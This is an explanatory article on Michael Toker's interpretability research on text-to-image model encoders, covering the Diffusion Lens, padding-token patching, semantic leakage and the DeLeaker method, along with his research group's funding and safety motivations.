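# Michael Toker's interpretability research and its bearing on AI safety

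## Toker's research, the Belinkov group and the models they study

Michael Toker is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. He works on interpretability, which examines the internals of trained AI models to work out how they produce their outputs. Most of his papers are about text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. One is about large language models, which write text, and whether their internal computations carry signs that an answer is wrong. This research bears on AI safety indirectly. Knowing where in a model's computation a bias or an error arises can help people remove the bias or catch the error before it reaches a user.

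### Career and papers

Toker studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Technion from 2017 to 2022 and started a direct doctoral track in October 2022, with Yonatan Belinkov as adviser, according to an older CV on his website. He also has a master's degree from the Technion, according to the Azrieli Foundation's *Michael Toker*, a profile of him as a graduate fellow. Technion (2024) announced his master's seminar for 29 January 2024, on the work that became his first interpretability paper. On his home page, Toker also reports an internship in Nvidia's AI group in Tel Aviv under Gal Chechik, a co-author of one of his papers. Technion's *Interpretability in Multimodal Models* (2026), the notice of his doctoral seminar, gives the date as 2 September 2026. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

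Toker is the first author of two of the main papers. In *Diffusion Lens* (2024), he, Orgad and colleagues generated images from the intermediate layers of the component that processes the prompt in text-to-image models. The paper appeared at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. *Padding Tone* (2025), by Toker, Ido Galil and colleagues, examines the filler that these models add to short prompts. It appeared at NAACL, ACL's North American counterpart.

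Toker shares first authorship on two later papers. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) traced how meaning spreads between the words of a prompt in *Follow the Flow*, published at ACL 2026. Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the features of one thing in a prompt from turning up on another in *DeLeaker*, published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both papers carry a note that the first two authors contributed equally. Guy Kaplan and Mor Ventura are listed first on the papers, but Toker's home page lists him first on both.

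Toker had a smaller part in the language-model study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which was presented at ICLR 2025. He is second of seven authors. Hadas Orgad, then also a doctoral student in Belinkov's group, is first and corresponding author and did some of the work during an internship at Apple. The study probably bears more directly on reliability than any of Toker's other papers. He was also second author of *NL-Eye* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that take in images by their outputs alone, asking them to pick the likelier cause or outcome of a pictured scene. People succeeded 85% of the time, while most of the 2024 models did no better than chance.

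Little is on record about what Toker wants his research to achieve. The abstract of his doctoral seminar includes the phrase "paving the way for more reliable and transparent generative AI". In the Azrieli Foundation's words, he seeks to mitigate unsafe behaviours in the outputs of multimodal models, "such as biased, misleading, or harmful responses". In the ethics statement of *Diffusion Lens*, Toker and colleagues give the transparency of text-to-image models as their primary objective and add that the method could reveal biases, although they did not focus on this. These short statements do not mention AI catastrophe, when very capable systems might arrive, or policy, so they give no grounds for attributing a view on those questions to him.

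### The Belinkov group's programme

Belinkov's group was using many of Toker's methods before he joined. One is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Toker and colleagues cite Belinkov's 2022 review of probing for its account of the method's flaws. Another is causal mediation analysis, in which a researcher changes an input or an internal quantity and observes the effect on the output. Jesse Vig, Belinkov and others used it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, and *Padding Tone* cites their study as one source of its own interventions.

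Two years later Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Belinkov worked on locating and editing factual associations inside a GPT model. The group then extended editing to text-to-image models. In 2023 Orgad, Bahjat Kawar and Belinkov published a method for editing these models' implicit assumptions, and Dana Arad, Orgad and Belinkov published one for updating the models through the component that encodes the prompt. Orgad and Arad also co-authored *Diffusion Lens*, so Toker's first interpretability paper developed alongside this work.

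Belinkov speaks about control more openly than Toker does. According to Technion (2025), he argued at a conference in May 2025 that people who do not understand how AI systems work will not be able to control them later, and that understanding them also makes it possible to correct biases. In Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he says he wants to detect hallucinations in advance and to delete knowledge such as instructions for building a bomb.

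Some of the group's money comes from funders with the same concerns. *Diffusion Lens*, *Padding Tone* and the language-model paper all acknowledge "an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy", a grant-maker. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Kaplan and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy funded Belinkov and Bau for an initiative on the "interpretable control" of AI. This may well be the same grant, but the acknowledgements don't include a title that would confirm it.

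*Padding Tone*, *Follow the Flow* and the language-model paper also list Control-LM, a European Research Council project. According to the European Union's project page, CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models*, the project aims to develop a framework for explaining the internal mechanisms of language models and controlling their behaviour safely. It plans to study how models store and recall information, how they reason, and how training affects them. It also plans to repair problems that alignment training introduces and to create a standard benchmark for the field.

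The grants show that these funders saw a link between interpretability and safety, but they are only weak evidence that any particular experiment bears on safety. The experiments on text-to-image models mostly measure whether a picture matches its prompt.

### From a prompt to a picture

*Diffusion Lens* uses the example prompt "a red dog and a white cat". A correct picture must show both animals, each in the right colour, so a white dog beside a red cat would be wrong. The text encoder, a language model, turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). The diffusion model then makes the picture, using those vectors as a guide.

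The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The seven words here are short and common, so each would normally be one token. A rarer word can be split into several, as in Kaplan and colleagues' example of "pelican", which becomes "pe", "lic" and "an". The encoder expects a fixed number of tokens, *N*, so if the prompt has only *k*, the software appends *N* − *k* padding tokens. In an ordinary language model, a mask keeps padding out of the computation, but *Padding Tone* points out that text-to-image models can use it like any other token.

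Each token enters the encoder as one vector. The encoder is a transformer, a stack of layers (24 in one of the encoders that Toker studied), and every layer takes the whole sequence of vectors and returns a new one:

hˡ⁺¹ = Fₗ(hˡ)

Here hˡ is the sequence that goes into layer *l*, and Fₗ is that layer's computation. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer, so "dog" has one hidden state after the first layer, another after the second, and so on up to the last.

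Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens. It scores how relevant each token is to each other token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. This is how information from "red" can enter the vector for "dog". Encoders differ in which tokens can draw on which. T5, the encoder in the Deep Floyd model and the main encoder in the newer FLUX model, is bidirectional, so every token can draw on every other. CLIP, which Stable Diffusion 2 uses, runs in one direction, so the vector for "dog" can draw on "red", which comes before it, but not on "cat", which comes after. The two were also trained on different tasks, T5 on modelling language and CLIP on matching images with captions. Results from one encoder therefore may not carry over to another.

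After the last layer, *L*, a normalisation step rescales the vectors, and the diffusion model takes over. Toker and colleagues write the whole process as

I = Diff(ln(hᴸ))

where *I* is the image and ln is the normalisation. The diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it step by step, and the encoded prompt steers each step. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each new seed. One picture of a red dog could be luck. For this reason the studies make several per prompt: four in *Diffusion Lens*, five in *Follow the Flow* and ten in *Padding Tone*.

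How the vectors steer the picture depends on the design of the diffusion model. The older design is the U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions and takes in the text through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL work this way. Each patch of the unfinished image produces a query vector, and each text token produces a key and a value. The attention weights are

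A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

with the queries in Q, the keys in K, and *d* the length of a key vector; softmax is the function that turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. Each row of A gives the share that one patch takes from each token, and a patch on its way to becoming the dog ought to take a good deal from "dog" and "red". The text gets nothing back. Its vectors stay exactly as the encoder left them, from the first step to the last.

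The newer design, the diffusion transformer, replaces the U-Net with a transformer. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, image patches and text tokens join a single sequence, and both produce queries, keys and values. The formula is the same, but Q and K now contain both text and image vectors. The vector for "dog" can therefore change as the picture forms, picking up information from the image. Ventura and colleagues credit this joint processing with more consistent results across the whole picture, but such models still mix up the things in a prompt, which is the problem their paper addresses.

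With a U-Net, the encoder's output is all the diffusion model receives about the prompt, so researchers can find all of that information by examining the output. With joint processing, the diffusion model goes on to update that output, so a token that carries nothing useful when it leaves the encoder may acquire useful information later. In both designs, a white dog can result from a bad encoding or from a diffusion model that misuses a good one, and the image alone does not show which.

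Language models, including the versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that Orgad and colleagues studied, also split text into tokens and pass vectors up through layers. Instead of using a diffusion model, they convert the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token, select one, append it to the text and repeat. They therefore have hidden states for the tokens of their own answers as well as for those of the question. When a researcher looks for signs of error in these states, it matters a great deal which token they examine.

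Toker's papers study hidden states with three techniques. All three need access to a model's internals, so the papers depend largely on openly available models. Decoding passes an intermediate layer's hidden states straight to the diffusion model, and the resulting picture shows what that model can generate from them. Patching replaces chosen vectors with others, for instance the vector for "dog" with one from a prompt made entirely of padding. Any consistent change in the output is evidence that the model was using the information in the original vector. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since a probe can also rely on spurious correlations. Kaplan and colleagues give this weakness as their reason for preferring interventions.

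## Images decoded from the layers of a text encoder

The Diffusion Lens, the decoding technique of Toker and colleagues, turns an encoder's intermediate hidden states into pictures.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the encoder has made of "a red dog and a white cat" by layer 8. They run the prompt through the encoder up to that layer and take the hidden states of all the tokens, padding included. They apply the normalisation that usually follows the last layer, then hand the result to the diffusion model, which makes a picture in the ordinary way:

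I = Diff(ln(hˡ))

The only difference from normal use is that hˡ stands where the final hᴸ would be, so the remaining layers drop out.

When Toker and colleagues left out the normalisation, the pictures were meaningless. It rescales the vectors into a form that the diffusion model can use, without adding information. Unlike a probe, the method needs no training, because every part of it comes from the already trained text-to-image model.

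The idea comes from the logit lens, a 2020 technique for language models such as GPT-2. A language model normalises its last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, W, to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with a hidden state from an earlier layer:

LogitLens(hˡ) = ln(hˡ)W

The top-scoring token is the one the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Toker and colleagues replaced W with the diffusion model.

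Both lenses rely on each transformer layer adding its result to the vectors it receives, so that the vectors' format tends to change slowly from layer to layer. The format does still change, and in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gives poor results on several language models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. To fix this, they trained a small translation step for each layer. Toker and colleagues avoided learned steps because these can add information of their own, so the Diffusion Lens doesn't correct for the change in format.

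### From a bag of concepts to a scene

Toker and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the CLIP text encoder, and Deep Floyd, which uses T5. For each prompt and each of four seeds, they decoded every fourth layer, which gave six pictures for Stable Diffusion and seven for Deep Floyd. Ten annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes in images, answered about 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether one contained a dog. GPT-4V gave 37% of the answers. The main results cover only prompts for which every final-layer picture was correct.

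In Deep Floyd, simpler prompts produced correct pictures at earlier layers. Single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, coloured objects between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. A cow was complete by layer 8 and a yellow dolphin by layer 16, while "a pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at layer 24.

Objects also tended to appear before the relation between them. For the prompt "a cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, and the image from layer 20 showed a cake with clouds as frosting. The cake was on the cloud only in the image from the last layer. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", which contains the things in the prompt but not the relations between them.

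The exact layer numbers are somewhat uncertain because annotators were told to lean towards "yes" and agreed only moderately on whether one of two objects was present (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Toker and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement to early layers in which the two objects blend. For common animals, kappa was 0.87.

T5 and CLIP differed in which of a caption's two objects appeared first in the decoded images. With T5, it was more often the head noun, the one the other noun depends on, such as "cat" in "a cat in a box" or "box" in "a pizza box". The head noun appeared first in about 51% of cases and the other noun in about 35%, regardless of their order in the caption. With CLIP, the object named earlier in the caption usually appeared first, in 58% of cases when its noun was the head and 55% when it was the dependent noun.

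Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoders' different training may explain this. CLIP's one-way attention could be a simpler explanation. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) points out that it lets information from the start of a prompt accumulate. That would favour the first noun regardless of the grammar. Each group also had only 40 captions, a small sample for differences of this size.

Common animals also appeared in earlier layers than rare ones. The kangaroo and other common animals appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, were mostly correct only near the top layers. Toker and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to sort common animals from rare ones, and checked the split against a large set of image captions. With T5, the images for a rare animal first showed some kind of animal, then a mammal, and finally the right species. With CLIP,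 the first meaningful image already looked much like the final one. In a test with 30 celebrities, a human figure appeared first, and the face became recognisable only in the final layers.

### Whether facts sit in particular layers

Toker and colleagues present these results as an alternative to the view that a language model stores facts in specific layers and looks them up there. Two of the studies they cite for that view came from their own group, including the one that concluded that a GPT model stores facts in its middle layers.

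The most direct counter-evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, which spoiled the picture. They then restored the clean output of one layer at a time. In the CLIP encoder, the right picture came back only when they restored the output of the first attention layer at the subject's last token. An editing method based on this finding could remove an artist's style or update an outdated fact in under a second.

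The two results may well be compatible, because they measure different things. The restoration experiment finds where clean information is enough to restore the picture while the later layers still run. The Diffusion Lens finds the first layer from which the diffusion model can draw the result. An encoder could retrieve a rare animal early but take many more layers to put it into a usable form. The best evidence for gradual retrieval also comes from T5, whereas Basu and colleagues found their single location in CLIP, and Toker's results also showed less gradual retrieval in CLIP than in T5.

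Basu and colleagues found that knowledge in the U-Net is spread over many components. Researchers have since tried to locate knowledge in newer diffusion models. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), for example, describes a way to find the layers that draw most on a concept's tokens and to suppress the concept by giving those layers a neutral prompt.

### Different causes behind the same wrong picture

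Of the study's findings, the failures bear most on reliability. Toker and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of cases failed for most kinds of prompt, and that more failed when the prompt had two coloured objects.

The prompts "a green cat and a blue rocket" and "a black bird and a green bear" both led to final images with something in the wrong colour. For the first prompt, intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, but the final layer failed to combine them. For the second, the bear was black at every decoded layer, so the encoder seems never to have produced a usable representation of a green bear.

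Toker and colleagues suggest that the species name "black bear" is common in the training data, so the word "black" elsewhere in the prompt pulls the bear towards that colour. This is plausible, but they report no test of it. If they are right, a frequent pairing in the training data can override an explicit instruction. Stereotypes might work in the same way, with the gender usually paired with an occupation overriding the one given in the prompt. The paper did not measure social bias, though. In the celebrity test, annotators checked whether the person in the picture had the celebrity's gender, but only as a step towards recognising the individual.

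Toker and colleagues counted how often each pattern occurred among prompts with two coloured objects for which at least 75% of the final pictures were wrong. In 40% of these failures in Deep Floyd and 70% in Stable Diffusion, they report that at least one object "did not appear at all" at earlier layers. Since they were counting objects in the correct colour, they probably mean that at least one object never appeared in its correct colour. In the remaining failures, each object had the right colour at some layer. They first describe the former pattern as a failure to give an object its colour because of a bias towards another colour, but their count may also include objects that were missing altogether. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often a learned association is to blame.

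In a separate count of failures of all kinds, about 80% of those on simple prompts (one coloured object, or two objects joined by "in" or "on") had a correct picture at some earlier layer. This was less common with two coloured objects and very rare with unfamiliar animals and celebrities, where the encoder presumably lacked the information.

The 80% figure is easy to overinterpret, because the earlier layers provide five or six extra attempts at each picture and some of those will succeed by luck. It also doesn't offer a ready way to fix the model, since the correct layer varies from prompt to prompt and somebody has to inspect the pictures to find it. The practical use is in diagnosis, because an encoder that loses a correct combination in its last layers needs a different repair from one that never forms the combination.

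### What a decoded picture is evidence of

These images are uncertain evidence about the middle layers, because the diffusion model was trained only on the encoder's final output and a state from layer 12 is unfamiliar input. If the rocket comes out pink at that layer, the encoder may not yet have connected "blue" with "rocket", or it may have done so in a form that the diffusion model cannot use. A correct picture is better evidence, because the diffusion model needs information to draw it. Some of that information may still come from the diffusion model's own training, especially when the object is common.

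Decoding also cannot show what the complete model uses, because in normal operation the layer 12 state goes to layer 13, not to the diffusion model. Finding that out takes an intervention, such as patching individual tokens, as in Toker's later work.

In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on the encoder's final output. They wanted to remove from each word's vector everything that came from the rest of the prompt. For "red" in second position, they encoded unrelated sentences with "red" in that position and averaged the vectors for "red". The average keeps the word's meaning and position but loses the influence of its particular neighbours. They then gave the diffusion model a prompt made entirely of such averages.

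Diffusion transformers mostly worked without context from the text encoder. Spingarn and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, and had an AI model compare each context-free picture with one made from the normal vectors. Their main measure, the non-inferiority rate, is the share of cases in which the context-free picture was not the worse of the two. It was between 65% and 74% on two standard sets of prompts and between 54% and 63% on a third. In most comparisons, pictures from the normal vectors were no worse than the context-free ones 70% to 90% of the time, so removing context did make the pictures worse overall. On long, detailed prompts the non-inferiority rate fell to between 41.5% and 57%. Newer models do not always depend less on their encoders. FLUX.2, the newest of the three, had the largest drop on one standard test, where its score for drawing two objects fell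 from 92.7 to 58.9.

The older U-Nets almost always failed. Their success rate was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the two models in Toker's study, and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL. These models also have different encoders from the newer ones. To control for this, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer on pictures of coloured shapes, using the same T5 encoder for both. The diffusion transformer reached 67.56% and the U-Net 26.27%.

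The near-zero figures probably exaggerate how much a U-Net depends on context. The pictures bore no relation to the prompts, but a model that lacked only context should still draw a cat and a rocket, perhaps with their colours mixed up. Stable Diffusion 2.1 does roughly that with early-layer states in the Diffusion Lens. The averaged vectors were probably also unfamiliar input, a problem the Lens shares. The comparison with a shared encoder is more convincing and supports the same conclusion.

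The original result therefore still holds for U-Nets. They depend heavily on the encoder to work out which colour belongs to which object, so it is informative to see the encoder do this late or fail to do it. Deep Floyd, which Spingarn and colleagues did not test, also has a U-Net. For diffusion transformers, the Diffusion Lens can still show how an encoder such as T5 builds up its representation of a prompt. But if the diffusion model can work out many of the relations from the words and their order, the encoder's last layers no longer determine whether the picture will be right.

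A diffusion model that can cope without context can still use it when it is there. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers to draw two shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". With a T5 encoder, hiding the words for the spatial relation made little difference, but hiding the word for the second shape cut accuracy on shape, colour and position by 50%. T5 had already put the relation into that word's vector, and the diffusion model read it from there. This also made the model fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced accuracy on position from 81% to 50%. These were toy models that, unlike FLUX, took in text through cross-attention, so the results show what a diffusion transformer can learn to do but don't establish what large ones do.

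### Later tools

The most direct extension of the Diffusion Lens applies it to image encoders instead of text encoders. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding Vision Transformers* that it worked on the whole state of a 48-layer image encoder, where the decoded pictures began to resemble the input around layer 30. The lens did not work well on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Their Diffusion Steering Lens amplifies the output of one head, holds the later components at the values they have for an image of pure noise, and decodes the result.

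They then tested the pictures by switching off individual heads. If a head's picture resembles the input image, switching off that head should change the encoder's output more than switching off one whose picture does not. This broadly held with the new method, but the link was weaker with the original Lens. The test used only eight images, and Takatsuki and colleagues warn that the amplification may alter what it is supposed to reveal.

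*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for examining and changing the internals of text-to-image models. It cites the Lens as one of the isolated techniques that the toolkit is meant to bring into a common framework, but does not use it in its case studies. The paper also describes the Lens as following concepts across denoising steps, when it actually decodes the text encoder's layers. Support for FLUX-style models was planned but not yet available.

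One of the Lens's main drawbacks is that people or another model must inspect thousands of pictures, which a newer method avoids. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a system to answer written questions about a diffusion model's internal state, and it could describe the final image from early denoising steps. Unlike the Lens, this system needs training, so its answers may also reflect what it learned in training.

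## Experiments that change tokens and attention

Decoding doesn't show which vectors a model relies on in normal use. Toker's later papers test this by changing the vectors, or the attention between them, and comparing the resulting images.

### Replacing tokens with blank padding

*Padding Tone* describes the basic procedure, called patching. The encoder processes a prompt such as "a red dog and a white cat" with its padding, then separately processes a sequence of the same length made up entirely of padding. The vectors from this second run, called clean pads, contain no information about the prompt. The researcher replaces some of the original vectors with clean pads and has the diffusion model generate an image from the mixture.

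Write *h* for a vector from the full prompt and *c* for a clean pad. With *k* prompt tokens in a sequence of *N*, the two main mixtures are:

- words only: [h₁ … hₖ, cₖ₊₁ … c_N]
- padding only: [c₁ … cₖ, hₖ₊₁ … h_N]

If the padding-only mixture still produces an image of a dog, the encoder must have moved information about the dog into the padding. Clean pads are real encoder output, so they should disrupt the diffusion model less than zeros or random numbers would.

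Toker's team tested six models on 500 prompts with ten seeds each, producing 5,000 pictures for every model and mixture. One of their measures was KID, which compares two sets of pictures. A score near 0 means the patched pictures are about as varied and realistic as the normal ones, and a high score means the two sets look different.

For four of the models (FLUX, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion XL), the developers froze a ready-made encoder and trained only the diffusion model. The padding these encoders output contained almost no information about the prompt. For FLUX, KID was 0.01 with words only and 14.52 with padding only.

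LLaMA-UNet, whose developers had trained a LLaMA language model to serve as the encoder for a U-Net, gave the opposite result. The padding contributed more to a normal picture than the words did, with a KID of 7.37 for words only and 0.48 for padding only. In LDM, an older model with a trained encoder, both carried meaning, but the words mattered more, with a KID of 0.88 for words only and 4.53 for padding only.

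Two models are a small sample from which to conclude that training causes padding tokens to carry information, but a further experiment strengthens the conclusion. The changes from LLaMA-UNet's image training are stored in a set of add-on weights. As the team reduced the strength of these weights, fewer padding tokens carried information.

The team also tested whether empty padding gains information during diffusion. They ran two diffusions side by side, one for the full prompt and one for padding alone, and swapped vectors before every attention block at every step. The FLUX pictures from padding alone scored 0.72 for similarity to the normal ones, against 0.46 for clean pads. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding produced a cosy style but not the scene.

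The team concluded that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use padding as "registers", which temporarily store visual detail, but they reported scores only for FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, where the text vectors never change, padding had no comparable role at either stage.

It is less clear how much FLUX relies on the information in its padding. When the team blanked the padding throughout, the pictures matched their prompts as well as normal ones did and scored 0.91 for similarity. Padding vectors in FLUX can also take in information from the unfinished image, so some of what they hold may be copied from the picture rather than needed to produce it.

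The result implies that if someone tries to remove a concept from a model like LLaMA-UNet by editing the vector for its name, a second copy may remain in the padding.

### Which tokens carry a word's meaning

Kaplan and colleagues used the same procedure on the words themselves. They kept the vector for a single token, replaced all the others with clean pads, and generated an image with the diffusion model. Of the three tokens in "pelican" ("pe", "lic" and "an"), only "lic" produced a pelican. They call a token like "lic" representative because its vector alone is enough to produce the whole item, which is a word or fixed phrase with one meaning, such as "hot air balloon".

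In FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, 89% of items had at least one representative token, and most had only one or two. But in SDXL-Turbo, which uses the CLIP encoder, 55% of items had none. CLIP gathers much of the prompt's meaning in a special token that marks the end of the text. Pictures generated from that token alone matched the whole prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for pictures generated from the full set of vectors.

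Blanking the unrepresentative tokens made FLUX-schnell slightly more accurate. Across 339 prompts, the failure rate fell from 16.5% (about 56 prompts) to 13% (about 44). Roughly 14 prompts went from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split, but the gain comes from only a few prompts.

Finding the representative tokens this way requires generating pictures for every token, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from a token's vector whether the token was redundant. The probe was right 83% of the time.

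### When one word changes another

An encoder has to let words influence each other so that it can use context to work out what an ambiguous word means. To measure this influence, Kaplan and colleagues generated two images of each item, one from its vectors in the full prompt and one from the item encoded by itself. If a second item appeared only in the image made with context, information had passed from the second item to the first. In "tree reflection in the lake", for example, information about the lake had entered the vectors for "reflection".

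This happened in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs. Some of this influence is harmless, as when "old" affects "man". The estimated rate of unintended influence was 6.5% after excluding pairs that describe a single thing.

Semantic leakage is the unintended transfer of meaning or visual features from one thing in a prompt to another. Given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the model draws a pedestrian crossing instead of the animal because the prompt mentions a bus station. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts like this, each with an ambiguous word that people understood from context but the model misinterpreted.

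The researchers then generated images from only the ambiguous word's vector, taken from the full prompt. In 93% of cases this vector gave the wrong meaning, while the same word encoded only with its own modifiers ("standing zebra") gave the right one. The encoder had therefore made the error before the diffusion model started.

Putting the clean vector into the full prompt repaired most of the pictures. Leakage fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev, the slower version. RAG-Diffusion, an existing method that confines each thing to its own box in the picture, reduced leakage only to 43% and 39%. Because the patch leaves the diffusion model unchanged, this is strong evidence that the encoder caused the leakage. The patch is less practical as a repair, because someone has to know which word was encoded wrongly and what it should have meant.

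The same prompts caused leakage 26% of the time in Google's Nano-Banana, a closed model. Kaplan and colleagues could not patch it, so they replaced the misleading word with a neutral one. For example, they changed "baseball" to "football" in a prompt about bats flying above a stadium. They take the result as evidence that leakage in the encoder is a general problem. The result does show that the misleading word causes the error, but not where in the model the error arises, because they had no access to the model's internals.

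### The businesswoman on the runway

In Toker's papers, the most direct evidence on bias comes from two prompts in the same study. The model drew a fashion runway for "a businesswoman on a runway" and an airport runway for "a businessman on a runway".

Kaplan and colleagues then generated pictures from only the vector for "runway". The type of runway still depended on whether the original prompt had mentioned a woman or a man, so the vector contained information about gender. When they replaced it with a vector for "runway" encoded without the rest of the prompt, the businesswoman appeared on an airport runway.

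This locates a stereotype more precisely than the finished image could, because a fashion runway in the image might equally have come from the diffusion model's own associations with women. But the example is an illustration, not a measured reduction in bias across many prompts. There is no count of how often gender shifts a word in this way, and no equivalent of WinoBias, a standard set of sentences about gender and occupations used in the language-model study.

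The repair also works only if a word's default meaning is acceptable. "Runway" encoded alone happens to mean an airport runway, but a word such as "nurse" may well have a stereotyped default, and patching that in would not remove the bias.

### Reducing leakage between look-alikes

Leakage also occurs when no word is ambiguous. Given "a cow and a horse in a farm", FLUX can draw a horse with a cow's ears and mouth. Ventura and colleagues designed DeLeaker for such cases. It changes attention scores while the model generates the image and needs no training.

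DeLeaker first locates each animal. For a cow, it averages the attention scores between each image patch and the word "cow", then assigns to the cow the patches that score more than 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. The resulting maps were already accurate at the first of the 20 denoising steps.

DeLeaker then suppresses attention between the animals. The cow's patches can no longer draw on the word "horse". They can still draw on the horse's patches, because animals that hug or play have to fit together in the picture, but not where the attention score is unusually high. Finally, DeLeaker strengthens the link between the cow's patches and the word "cow".

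For a patch that belongs to thing *i*, with *s* as its attention score towards some other token, the new score is:

- −∞ if the token is a word for another thing, *j*
- −∞ if the token is an image patch of *j* and s > μᵢⱼ + 2σᵢⱼ
- 1.2 × s if the token is a word for *i*
- s in all other cases

Here μᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores between the two things' patches, and softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of zero. The equation in the 2025 preprint swaps some indices. As printed, it would cut the link between the cow and the word "cow" and strengthen the link between the cow and the word "horse". The paper's text and Ventura and colleagues' project page describe the version given here.

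To test the method, they built SLIM, a dataset of 1,130 pictures with visible leakage. They generated 4,000 pictures of similar animals or similar fruits and vegetables with FLUX-dev, filtered them automatically, then checked the remaining ones by hand.

Gemini 1.5, a Google model, judged that DeLeaker improved 55.8% of the 840 SLIM pictures of animal pairs and worsened 18.8%. The best simple alternative, adding a description of each animal to the prompt, improved 46.7% and worsened 27.6%.

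In a sample of about 60 images, human annotators found that DeLeaker improved 67.8% and made 6.8% worse, while the added descriptions improved 61.3% and made 24.2% worse. By their judgement, DeLeaker's main advantage is that it makes fewer images worse. On SANA, another diffusion transformer, both methods improved 64% of images, but DeLeaker changed the original images much less.

Ventura and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives Gemini's judgements for the same 840 pictures.

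| Version of DeLeaker | Improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.8% | 18.8% |
| Without strengthening each thing's link to its own words | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| Without blocking attention to the other thing's words | 50.6% | 21.4% |
| Without blocking attention between the things' patches | 56.4% | 16.9% |
| Strengthening only | 51.2% | 17.6% |

Strengthening accounts for most of the improvement, and blocking attention between patches seems to add nothing. The paper reports a 29% reduction from removing the block on the other thing's words, but this figure is the sum of separate relative falls in major and minor improvements. The total share of improved pictures fell by only about five percentage points.

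### Where leakage begins

The two studies appear to disagree about the cause of leakage. Kaplan and colleagues trace it to the encoder, while Ventura and colleagues conclude from their ablation that it comes from faulty alignment between text and image during diffusion.

Differences in the test cases explain most of the disagreement. The encoder study used ambiguous words, for which the encoder can represent the wrong meaning. DeLeaker's tests used animals and fruits that look alike. "Cow" and "horse" each have an obvious meaning, so the encoder may represent both correctly, but the diffusion model may still blend the animals' ears.

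The evidence for the encoder's role is stronger, because Kaplan and colleagues found the wrong meaning in the vector before they repaired it. DeLeaker's ablation compares only changes made during diffusion, so it cannot rule out that the encoder contributes. A stronger link to the word "horse" could also compensate for a problem that began elsewhere.

Missing objects provide separate evidence that both the text encoder and the diffusion model can fail. When an item had no representative token and did not appear in the picture, Kaplan and colleagues passed its encoded vectors to T5's text-generating half and had it generate a description. The description was right in 67% of cases. For "tuba", T5 described a musical instrument that the diffusion model had failed to draw. In the other 33%, the encoder's representation seemed to be incomplete or wrong.

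### Where a colour joins its object

The Diffusion Lens showed that the encoder matches colours to the right objects in its later layers. But Kaplan and colleagues report that in the phrase "a green dog", the encoder's final vector for "dog" contains no visual information about green.

The two findings are compatible because the Lens passes every token's vector to the diffusion model. A green dog can therefore come from the vectors for "green" and "dog" together, even if neither would produce one alone. The vector for "green" might encode that it describes the dog, or the diffusion model might infer this from word order.

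Wang and colleagues showed that a diffusion transformer can learn to do this itself. In one version of their toy model, they replaced the encoder with a fixed random vector for each word plus a signal for its position, so no vector held information about neighbouring words. The model still learned to draw two shapes in the right colours and places. One attention head used the spatial words to mark where the first shape should go, and another drew each shape from its own word. Switching off the spatial head cut position accuracy from 67% to 33%. Without the position signal, the model became much worse at matching colours to shapes.

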